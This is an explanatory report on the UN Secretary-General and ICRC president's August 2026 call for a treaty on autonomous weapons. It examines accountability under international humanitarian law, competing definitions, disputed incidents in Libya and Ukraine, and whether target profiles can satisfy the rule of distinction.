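# Accountability and international humanitarian law in the UN's August 2026 warning on autonomous weapons

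## What the UN and the Red Cross said in August 2026, and the law they invoked

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some, such as landmines, are old and simple. Navies have used others for years to shoot down incoming missiles, and newer types can wait in the air over an area until a target appears. Governments have been discussing in Geneva since 2014 whether these weapons need their own international rules, and part of the discussion is about who is responsible for the harm when one strikes the wrong target.

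On 25 August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, issued a joint appeal on autonomous weapons. The ICRC, a neutral humanitarian organisation founded in 1863, works to protect victims of armed conflict and promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought. Guterres and Spoljaric warned that machines were close to targeting people on their own, and that if states failed to act, it would become harder to establish who was responsible for errors and breaches of the rules.

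### The appeal of 25 August

The ICRC published the full text, which is short and mostly concerns urgency. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that their concerns had not changed since a 2023 appeal, but that the risks had grown and the world was now "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". No existing rule of IHL mentions autonomous weapons by name, and the two leaders did not claim otherwise. This gap is part of why they want a treaty.

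They also wrote that weapon technology had advanced at record speed since 2023 and that regulation had fallen further behind it. Some of the scientists and engineers who develop these systems had themselves raised the alarm.

Guterres and Spoljaric mentioned accountability in only one sentence. They predicted that if states do nothing, future generations will inherit a world in which accountability is "increasingly elusive" and "responsibility for errors and breaches of applicable rules becomes harder to establish". This is a fairly modest forecast, since they did not say that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. They cited no case in which investigators had tried and failed to find a responsible person, and they did not explain why this would become harder. Human rights groups make a more specific claim in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous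 weapons* (2026), a Reuters report from the same day. They fear that an AI-driven weapon may fail to recognise an injured or surrendering soldier, and that prosecutors in a later war crimes case would then struggle to hold anyone to account.

Guterres and Spoljaric asked states to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument (in practice, a treaty) with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". They named the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which the UN had scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva, as the occasion for deciding this. The CCW is a treaty of 128 states that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through attached protocols. Its members decide by consensus, and they have given the subject of autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group).

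Because decisions require consensus, a few objectors can stop a negotiation from starting. The Irish Times notes that Russia and the United States are among the states that have opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient.

### What the officials added that day

Alessandra Vellucci, who directs the UN's information service in Geneva, read the appeal aloud at a press briefing. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, chief of service at the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, and Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, then took questions.

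Régimbal's main worry, in UN Geneva's (2026) summary, was the ethical one that some decisions, above all the decision to take a life, have to stay with human beings. She said that a decision in November to open negotiations would show that the CCW could still respond to a weapons technology before it became entrenched. She cautioned that states had not yet begun to negotiate, that they alone would settle what a treaty contained, and that the process was unlikely to happen fast. In UN Geneva's video report *Autonomous weapon controls*, she also gave a practical reason to act quickly: autonomous functions are getting cheaper and easier to add to weapons that armies already own.

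Gisel made most of the legal argument. He said IHL requires people to decide whether, when and where to use force. An autonomous weapon makes this difficult because circumstances can change after someone switches it on. A combatant may surrender or be wounded, and so gain protection from attack. Civilians may enter the area, or the weapon may meet a situation that nobody foresaw. Gisel was especially uneasy about weapons controlled by increasingly complex AI, which their operators may find harder to understand and predict. He said nobody had confirmed a fully autonomous attack on people, though he thought events were moving toward one.

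The UN and the Red Cross want to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the use of others, although the phrase "killer robots", common in headlines, can suggest that they want to abolish them all. Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, observes that the appeal stops short of a blanket ban, and Gisel was explicit about this. According to Larson (2026), in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, he said that bans were essential for unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of the force used, and for anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target human beings directly. A treaty would leave other autonomous weapons, probably including a warship's automatic missile defences, lawful within limits on area, duration and force.

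The appeal itself names neither category. Gisel was restating the ICRC's established position, which also appears in its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. The paper also proposes limiting the types of target and the situations in which armed forces may use the remaining weapons.

Larson quotes Guterres, a month before the appeal, as saying that international law must ban machines that select a target and take a life "without human control and judgement". His criterion, whether people control the killing, differs slightly from the ICRC's, which are what the weapon targets and whether its user can predict what it will do. Most weapons that fail one test would probably fail the other, but drafters would have to choose between them, and the choice could matter for, say, a weapon that targets people but is closely supervised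 by a human.

### The 2023 appeal and its deadline

Guterres and Spoljaric made their first joint appeal in October 2023. They asked world leaders to open negotiations on a treaty and conclude them by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). By 2026, negotiations had not begun. In August 2026, they asked only that negotiations start, and they set no date for finishing.

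The older text, which appears in the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, spells out what the later one leaves to officials. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for limits on where, when and for how long armed forces may use them, on the targets and on the scale of force. It also calls for a requirement that people be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off.

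The 2026 appeal also treats responsibility differently. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that states and individuals "remain accountable for any violations" under existing law. They were concerned then that states could disagree about how general rules apply to these weapons. The 2026 appeal adds the concern that responsibility is becoming harder to establish. The two positions are compatible. After a hit-and-run, for example, the driver is liable even if the police never find out who was driving. Neither appeal settles whether autonomous weapons create a similar problem of proof or a deeper problem in which nobody is legally responsible.

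### Jaura's essay on the wider debate

*The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, an essay by the journalist Ramesh Jaura (2026), sets out the accountability worry more fully. The news service IDN published it on 18 August 2026, a week before the appeal, and it also circulated under the title "When Machines Decide Who Dies". It therefore reports the general debate rather than the joint statement, though their arguments overlap.

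Jaura imagines a case in which an autonomous weapon kills a man and responsibility passes from one party to the next. The commander cannot explain why the system chose him. The developer might say that the armed forces used the system outside its intended conditions, and the manufacturer might blame the military operator. The man's family never learns which data or software process led to the attack. Jaura adds that IHL does not allow responsibility to vanish in this way, because it lies with people and cannot pass to a weapon.

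The sequence is hypothetical, and Jaura names no incident in which it has happened. Even if several parties would like to escape responsibility, the law may not let them. Companies and officials also blame one another after plane crashes and bridge collapses, and courts still apportion fault.

Jaura is more useful on what real human control would require. The person in charge needs to know enough about how the system works, understand the surroundings in which it will operate, and have the time to assess a target and the authority to intervene or abort. He also lists clear legal responsibility for the consequences. An operator with a few seconds to approve hundreds of machine recommendations meets few of these conditions. Jaura therefore wants new rules to cover decision-support systems as well, which suggest or rank targets but leave the decision to attack to a person.

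Legal responsibility fits poorly with the other items in his list. A commander either has knowledge, time and authority at the time or lacks them, and they are the usual grounds for holding the commander responsible. If control also requires responsibility, the argument starts to become circular.

Jaura also concedes that greater precision can save lives. A weapon that picks out a military vehicle among civilian traffic may do less damage than conventional artillery, and a drone that cancels its attack when civilians appear would be safer than a weapon nobody can recall. Human soldiers feel fear, anger and prejudice, and they have committed atrocities with the simplest weapons. But he argues that accuracy helps only if someone has first lawfully decided whom or what to attack, because an entirely accurate weapon can still kill the wrong person.

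That is right, but it does not show whether people under fire, with poor information, settle the question better than a well-tested machine would. Jaura says the proper comparison is between different systems in real conditions, with deception, faulty software and commanders under stress, but he does not attempt it.

### International humanitarian law in outline

For humanitarian reasons, IHL limits the effects of armed conflict. The ICRC's 2022 factsheet *What is International Humanitarian Law?* distinguishes it from the law on whether a state may go to war, which the UN Charter governs. IHL applies once an armed conflict begins, and equally to all sides, whoever started the fighting. A country resisting an invasion must therefore use its autonomous weapons under the same rules as the invader.

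International humanitarian law binds states, as well as organised armed groups in conflicts intense enough to count as war. It does not cover riots or isolated acts of violence.

Its core treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined. They protect wounded and sick soldiers on land, the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, is more important for the choice of targets. It has 175 parties, but several major military powers have not joined. A United Nations list from June 2024 shows the United States and Israel only under a separate protocol on a protective emblem, and does not include India, Pakistan, Iran or Türkiye. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it. China, Russia and Ukraine are parties. The Protocol therefore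 binds Russia and Ukraine as a treaty in their current war, but does not bind the United States or Iran as a treaty in a war between them.

Customary law fills much of this gap, since its rules don't depend on a state signing a treaty. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice and do so because they accept it as law. The ICRC's *Customary IHL* explains that this second element separates a legal rule from a policy. An army that holds its fire near schools to avoid bad publicity is following a policy, but a manual that tells its soldiers the law requires this is evidence of custom. The ICRC published a large study of such practice in 2005, and its database now contains 161 customary rules. They include the main rules on attack, many of which bind armed groups as well as states. Not every article of Protocol I has become custom, and governments outside the treaty can dispute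 the details, but they cannot defend an attack on civilians by saying that they never ratified it.

Under the IHL rule of distinction, armed forces may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. Nobody may attack a person who is hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture). IHL also prohibits weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, weapons whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires, and weapons of a nature to cause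 unnecessary suffering.

If an enemy radar station stands beside a farmhouse, the principle of distinction permits an attack on the radar because it is a military objective. The commander must still consider whether the likely harm to the family in the farmhouse would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the radar, and whether a smaller warhead or a different hour would spare them. If a column of refugees appears on the road, she may have to call off the attack.

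The CCW's member states reaffirmed in 2019 that these rules apply to autonomous weapons, although none was written with such weapons in mind. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that the duties fall on human commanders and combatants, who must determine whether an attack is lawful, cannot delegate that determination to a machine, and remain accountable for it. The difficulty is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target and probably will not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The paper takes no position on whether courts and armies can hold such a user to account in practice, an issue it lists as outside its scope.

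### Breaking the law and committing a war crime

Any breach of IHL is a violation, and the state or armed group behind it must answer for it. War crimes are serious violations for which a court can punish an individual. The Geneva Conventions require states to provide criminal penalties for the gravest violations, called "grave breaches", which are war crimes. The International Criminal Court can also try people for war crimes, but according to the ICRC factsheet, it should step in only when a state with jurisdiction is genuinely unable or unwilling to prosecute.

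In the radar station example, if the commander launches without looking at a fresh photograph on her desk that shows the refugees on the road, her state has very likely breached the duty to take precautions, whatever she knew or intended. To convict her of a war crime, a prosecutor would normally also have to prove a guilty state of mind. The International Criminal Court's statute, for instance, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Carelessness is not usually enough. If she instead checked everything she feasibly could, and the refugees came round the bend seconds before impact, too late for anyone to stop the missile, it is possible that nobody broke any rule, even though civilians died.

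The joint appeal refers to "errors and breaches", which covers both honest mistakes and unlawful attacks, and does not mention crimes. The human rights groups in the Reuters report were talking about war crimes cases. The warning can therefore be true of criminal cases but false of claims against a state. A prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew and intended, and a weapon that chooses its own target could make that much harder. A claim against a state does not normally depend on identifying that person, because a state is responsible for breaches by its armed forces regardless of which member launched the weapon.

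## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and whether one has attacked people

Governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, so people can accept a battlefield report as accurate and still disagree about whether it describes one. The ICRC and many states use a broad definition that covers any weapon that picks and attacks its own targets once someone has switched it on.

AI is not part of the definition. In its questions and answers on military AI, the ICRC notes that air-defence systems can be autonomous weapons even though they generally run on simple, rule-based software. A drone that uses AI only to navigate or film the ground is not an autonomous weapon.

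### From activation to strike

When a sailor sets a warship's anti-missile gun to automatic, the gun's radar measures whatever is flying nearby. A computer compares the readings with a target profile, in this case the speed and heading typical of an incoming missile. If they match, the gun fires. The sailor in effect approved all such shots in advance, so nobody approves each one.

Other weapons sense heat, light, shape, weight, sound or radio signals, but the sequence is the same. In a weapon that uses machine learning, engineers may train the software on images of, say, tanks instead of writing the profile down. The software then reacts to anything that resembles those images closely enough, and even the engineers may be unable to say exactly what that includes.

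A target profile describes a type of thing, not an individual one, so the user does not know at launch what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. How much the user doesn't know varies. A soldier who buries a mine knows exactly where it will explode, but not who will set it off or whether that will happen tomorrow or in thirty years. The warship's crew doesn't know which missile the gun will hit or when, but does know that whatever it hits will be close to the ship and moving fast. The user of a munition that circles over a wide area for hours doesn't know the specific target, the time or the place.

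For the ICRC, the key difference between artillery and autonomous weapons is that an artillery crew chooses where and when to strike. The crew still can't be completely certain of the result, as with any weapon, because someone may walk into the target area while the shell is in the air. The ICRC also objects to describing autonomous weapons as making a "decision", since a person always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, however little that person knows about what will follow.

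### "Identify", "lethal" and "functionally"

The chair of the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) keeps a running draft of what its members might accept. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". It must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening while it does so. The draft is provisional, since the members treat nothing as agreed until they have agreed on everything.

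The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented his changes to observers in January 2026. He had put "identify" back beside "select and engage", according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Critics feared that the extra verb would narrow the definition. Acheson does not explain why, but presumably it is because a weapon has to meet the condition set by each verb. Suppose technicians load a munition with the radio signature of one model of enemy radar. The state that owns the munition could argue that the technicians identified the target and the munition merely found it, so the definition and any rules attached to it don't apply.

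To address this worry, the chair added a sentence under which a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Some observers thought this inadequate. I think it deals with the radar example fairly well, but it does not cover a weapon so crude that no part of it could be described as identifying anything.

The word "lethal" comes from the group's mandate. It is a problem because the same munition can destroy an empty radar or kill the crew inside it, so a state that read the word literally could exempt any weapon it meant to use only on equipment. The draft prevents this by including weapons that can be used merely to damage objects or cause injury. In den Bosch also deleted a passage defining "lethal", so the word remains in the name but has little effect on what the definition covers. The ICRC omits the word.

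He also added "functionally", and Acheson gives no reason for the change. It probably means that a weapon's parts need not be in one casing. A scout drone, a computer in a truck and a launcher a few kilometres away would form one autonomous weapon if together they find a target and fire on it without human intervention. Without the word, a state might claim that its launcher is ordinary because the targeting software is somewhere else.

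The draft also leaves open whether to exclude "certain types of systems", which it does not name. States with automatic defences on their ships have an obvious interest in that clause.

### Where five weapons fall

A landmine is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, though the ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" ones. A soldier arms the mine and leaves, and it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. Its target profile is just a weight threshold, so a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier. The expert group's wording fits mines less well, since it is odd to say that a pressure plate identifies anything. The difference matters little in practice, because mines have their own treaties.

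A ship's close-in gun counts as an autonomous weapon when it runs on automatic, but not when a sailor has to approve each shot. This complicates drafting a treaty, as Gisel acknowledged at the August briefing. According to UN Geneva, he said that a number of weapons can work either by remote control or autonomously. A gun running on automatic still counts as autonomous if a sailor can stop it. The ICRC says that human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians.

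Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air for a target. It circles until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives on the source. Its operators choose the area and the type of target but not the particular radar, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon.

Drones that lock on to a target are the systems most often confused with autonomous weapons. In a typical case, an operator watching a video feed marks a tank, and jamming then cuts the link. The drone's software keeps the tank in the middle of the picture and steers the drone into it. This drone falls outside the definition because a person chose that specific tank at that moment, and the software only steered. If the drone lost the tank in smoke and searched for a similar vehicle, it would count as an autonomous weapon.

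Until recently, lock-on was the only large-scale use of machine vision in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. A Ukrainian study, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), similarly distinguishes homing in on a target from choosing one. Russia already uses drones and missiles that continue to home in after losing contact with the operator. Ukrainian intelligence also reports newer ones that can search for objects and choose which to attack.

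A decision-support system does not count as an autonomous weapon as long as a person decides on each attack. Formally, this holds even if the person approves the software's suggestions within seconds. The ICRC warns that people under time pressure tend to trust such suggestions too readily. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore cover only one of two systems that produce much the same strikes at much the same speed.

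### Libya, 2020

Mines are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's own definition, and they have killed people for more than a century. Gisel told the same briefing that automatic weapons on ships had caused casualties among combatants. When he said that nobody had yet confirmed an attack on people by "fully autonomous weapons", he must therefore have meant something narrower than that definition, presumably weapons that search for people and attack them.

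For several years, the usual candidate for an autonomous weapon that had attacked people was the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, the UN panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Libya reported that in 2020 forces allied to the Tripoli government had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

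The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, though many newspapers reported this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The panel also did not explain how it knew which mode the drones were in, and an operator can fly the Kargu-2 manually. STM's chief executive said later in 2021 that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, though the publicity gave the company a strong motive to say so. The passage is weak evidence that a drone acted autonomously, and even weaker evidence that anyone died as a result. The ICRC cites it only as one example of a trend toward offensive loitering munitions.

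### The Bakhmut test, 2024

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, made a more direct claim to New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. According to Tom's Hardware's retelling, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front line, set to find and attack targets with no link to an operator and no video sent back. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones later flew over the area, and the quadcopters were reported to have killed or destroyed "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

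If this account is accurate, the kind of attack that Guterres and Spoljaric warned was close had already happened two years before their warning. But the account comes from one man with a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which hedges the story with "if true", reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed, and he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that need a human only at the last step. The deaths are also inferred from footage taken afterwards on a heavily shelled front, which can show bodies but may not show what killed them.

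On the other hand, he was describing something that his own country's rules forbid, which is a strange thing to invent at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. The claim should be taken seriously and investigated. Instead, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece from the week before the Geneva conference, states as fact that the drones killed at least two combatants, relying on coverage of the same interview.

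### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

Much more is known about an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August, the day before the joint appeal.

Meduza lists evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was a Molniya, one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniya wrecks had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they contained the Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the experts could view its stored terrain images and read code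 that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would pick the final target, such as a propane tank.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building beside the petrol station and blew up there. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

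By the Ukrainian account, this was an autonomous weapon, but only narrowly. The operator chose the site and knew roughly when the drone would arrive. The software chose only among the objects at the petrol station. If the operator had loaded a picture of one particular tank, the drone would have been much closer to the lock-on case.

However, the drone did not attack people in the sense Gisel meant. Staples (2026) notes in *The AI drone that killed on its own* that its makers had trained it on infrastructure. The three victims died because it hit something on the way, which could also have happened with a pre-programmed missile that does not select targets. So Gisel's statement and the Ukrainian account can both be true. When a journalist raised the case at the August briefing, neither Gisel nor Régimbal would comment.

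The evidence is also better for this type of drone than for this particular one. Ukrainian officials showed the American reporters two other wrecks containing the Nvidia module, and The Insider reports that Nvidia recognised its product in the photographs. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Ukraine is at war with Russia and gains from publicity about Russian autonomous weapons. It is also running its own tests in Crimea, with no reported deaths so far. Still, investigators had found similar wrecks before July, and Ukraine says the Russian trials in Zaporizhzhia began in May. Russia has probably flown drones meant to pick their own targets. It remains unconfirmed that one has deliberately attacked a person, and only the Bakhmut story, of the three, clearly alleges it.

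### Why wreckage and video prove so little

Whether a weapon was autonomous depends on what its software was doing just before the strike, and the strike usually destroys the computer. The surviving parts can be ambiguous. A missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering by radio, but a missile flying to fixed coordinates also needs no operator, and it does not select its own target. Operators control some drones in Ukraine through a thin fibre-optic cable, so investigators have to rule that out too.

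The terrain images on the Nvidia module are no better as proof, since a drone can use them to stay on course. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN note that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by comparing pictures of the ground in the 1980s. The code is the strongest evidence because it lists objects to attack, which has little to do with navigation. Investigators could read it only because the Russians had not encrypted it, a mistake they can easily correct. But the code shows what a drone was able to do, which may differ from what it did on a given flight.

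In video from the ground, a drone diving on a truck looks the same whether a pilot, a lock-on system or a target profile is guiding it. Footage from the drone would help more, but a drone without a communications link cannot transmit any. According to Kokhanovskyy, even the people who launched the drones in the Bakhmut test could not watch what the drones did.

The best proof would be a log of what the drone's sensors detected, which target profile this matched and whether anyone approved the strike. The log could be stored on the drone or sent to its operators before impact. The attacking side is the most likely to have it and has little reason to publish it.

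## Distinction: whether a target profile can separate lawful from unlawful targets

A target profile consists of sensor readings. The rule of distinction depends on other facts, such as whether a man is still fighting or who is using a lorry, so a profile helps identify lawful targets only where the readings reliably indicate those facts.

### The rule and the people it binds

Four articles of Additional Protocol I contain most of the rule of distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to apply the rule "at all times". Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited. Article 52 defines military objectives. Article 41 sets the conditions for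 being hors de combat. It protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" or who is wounded and can no longer defend himself, unless he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the Geneva expert group, points out that the rules of distinction impose duties on combatants and parties to the conflict, not on machines. The ICRC agrees. A weapon therefore doesn't have to be able to tell a soldier from a civilian, provided its user can ensure in some other way that it will strike only lawful targets. For example, a warship's crew can run an anti-missile gun on automatic in the open ocean because they know that nothing civilian flies at a ship as fast as a missile.

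The user has to work out before launch whether the target profile can separate lawful from unlawful targets. According to the ICRC's position paper, that means considering every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, and allowing for changes the user could reasonably foresee.

### Unlawful weapons, unlawful uses and mistakes

When an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, the weapon itself may have been unlawful, or the way someone used it, or neither.

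In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013), Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, argues that a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians can still be lawful in itself. He was answering Human Rights Watch, which had argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons would lack this ability and that governments should ban them. An army might send such a weapon against a tank formation in a remote desert, as long as it can confine the weapon to that area. Schmitt makes a similar argument about the Scud missiles Iraq fired at cities during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Those attacks were unlawful because the missiles were too inaccurate to hit the military objectives there reliably. But he argues that the Scud itself was not an unlawful weapon, because Iraq could also fire it at troops in open desert. Schmitt accepts that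 a weapon designed to attack people in towns would have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and that otherwise it would be indiscriminate by nature.

The ICRC sets a stricter test, under which users must be able to use a weapon lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances. It thinks some AI weapons would fail because their users could not understand, predict or explain what would trigger a strike. Its examples are software that keeps learning after launch and drone swarms whose combined behaviour nobody designed. The United States accepts a narrower version, saying that a missile would appear to be inherently indiscriminate if its software performed erratically and it hit civilian objects at random.

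For distinction, predicting what a weapon will strike matters more than explaining why. A commander doesn't need to know how a neural network recognises a tank if thorough tests show how often it is right. But tests cover only the conditions the testers thought of, and without an explanation it is hard to tell whether the results will hold in snow, or against an enemy who has started covering tanks with tarpaulins.

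A civilian death can also be a mistake that breaks no rule. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway because he had believed, wrongly, that Soviet troops were close behind him. Lawyers take from the case the general standard that courts judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review that defends autonomous weapons, relies heavily on this standard.

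The standard of judging attackers by the information they had at the time fits autonomous weapons awkwardly. It excuses a soldier who mistakes a farmer for a sniper, because he did not expect to. But if testers have found that a weapon mistakes one civilian lorry in fifty for an armoured vehicle, the commander who launches it knows that it will probably hit some lorries, though not which ones. That error rate is part of the information available at launch, so the same standard may count against the commander.

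### Objects: the tank and the bus

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars usually qualify by nature. The ICRC's examples of other military objectives are a hill, a hotel where troops are staying and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

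The ICRC's preferred example of the difficulty is a civilian bus, which it uses in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Suppose soldiers requisition a city bus at eight in the morning, ride it towards the front and return it at ten. During that time, the bus may be a military objective because of its use. At noon it is full of commuters, but its shape, weight and engine heat are the same as before. If someone releases a munition at nine with a profile that matches the bus, and the munition hits the bus at noon, it has struck a civilian object even though the profile worked as designed.

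Better image recognition would not solve this, because the bus's status depends on something a picture may not show. A drone that followed the bus all morning might detect the soldiers getting off, and Schmitt expects some weapons to watch potential targets for long periods. But the software would then have to infer the bus's status from those observations, which is much harder than matching a profile. Military objectives by purpose are even harder to identify, because their status depends on what the enemy intends to do.

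Objects that are military by nature cause fewer problems because their status is more stable and they look less like civilian objects. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon built to match the sonar signature of one type of submarine, but civilians fleeing in trucks may well trigger a weapon meant for utility trucks that the enemy has taken over. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Earlier versions of the Geneva draft contained this restriction, but the version the experts considered in August 2026 did not.

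Some errors would remain even with this limit. A tank displayed outside a museum would match a target profile based on shape, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concedes that some anti-tank weapons may attack heavy construction vehicles.

The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 shows what can happen without the limit. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, says the Russian developers had trained the drones to target fuel canisters, and that treating all fuel canisters as targets is likely a war crime. His argument about distinction is sound, because fuel at a city petrol station is not military by nature, and when in doubt an attacker must presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. A conviction would also require evidence of what the attacker believed. By the Ukrainian account, an operator chose that particular petrol station, so a prosecutor would want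 to know whether he believed the army was refuelling there, and why.

### People: the fighter, the wounded and the surrendering

In a war between regular armies, uniforms help distinguish combatants from civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that software can already recognize combat dress, perhaps about as well as a soldier in the same position. But medics and chaplains also wear uniforms, and attacking them is unlawful.

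Civilians who join in the fighting are harder for a target profile to identify. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them, he remains protected from attack. If he is taking them to the enemy, soldiers may lawfully attack him while he does it. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. Civilians can also take a direct part in the fighting by acting as lookouts or phoning in the position of a target. In some civil wars, ordinary people carry rifles for their own safety.

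*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that human soldiers can't identify such people either, and that the law requires them to hold their fire when in doubt. Programmers could set a weapon to treat anyone without a uniform as a civilian until that person openly uses a weapon against troops or civilians. This rule would spare the lookout, which is acceptable, but it would work less well for a shopkeeper who points a rifle at looters.

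There is no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that the United States and Canada read a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium read it as surrender. It also worries that a soldier putting down his rifle to raise his hands may look, to a sensor, much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that Article 41 requires a clear expression of surrender, so nobody has to infer an unexpressed intention. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that software can reliably recognise a person laying down arms and raising his hands, and that some existing platforms already do so. Recognising those gestures does little for a man who is trapped under rubble and shouting, unless the weapon also has a microphone and can interpret his language.

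The argument about the wounded depends on how much an attacker can know. A wounded soldier isn't automatically protected, since he may still be fighting. An infantryman clearing a trench must not shoot a wounded man if he can hear him screaming and see that he has dropped his rifle. A pilot passing overhead at speed can't see this, and the law does not expect him to. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concludes that what the law requires of an autonomous weapon's user will likewise depend on the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting.

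This reading of the law is fair for a missile but produces an odd result for a small quadcopter. The drone may come as close to the wounded man as the infantryman did, while its user sits ten kilometres away and receives no video. If the user's legal duty depends only on what he could see, an army could reduce its obligations by removing the video link. A better reading would base the duty on the information the army could feasibly have had, given the equipment it chose to send.

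A person's status can also change in seconds, and the user may have launched the weapon an hour earlier. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations, which is one reason it wants a treaty to ban such use. It also says that sending weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity, especially in swarms, could breach the separate rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Kokhanovskyy's remark that the Bakhmut drones would kill everything they saw comes close to describing such an attack. If the software literally worked that way, the drones would also have killed a Russian soldier who dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

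The ICRC's argument is weaker when applied to civilians than to wounded soldiers. Some stretches of the front have no civilians left, and an army can check this from the air before launching a weapon. But it can't find a stretch without wounded soldiers, especially after the first few strikes.

### An invented example: 500 vehicles on a road

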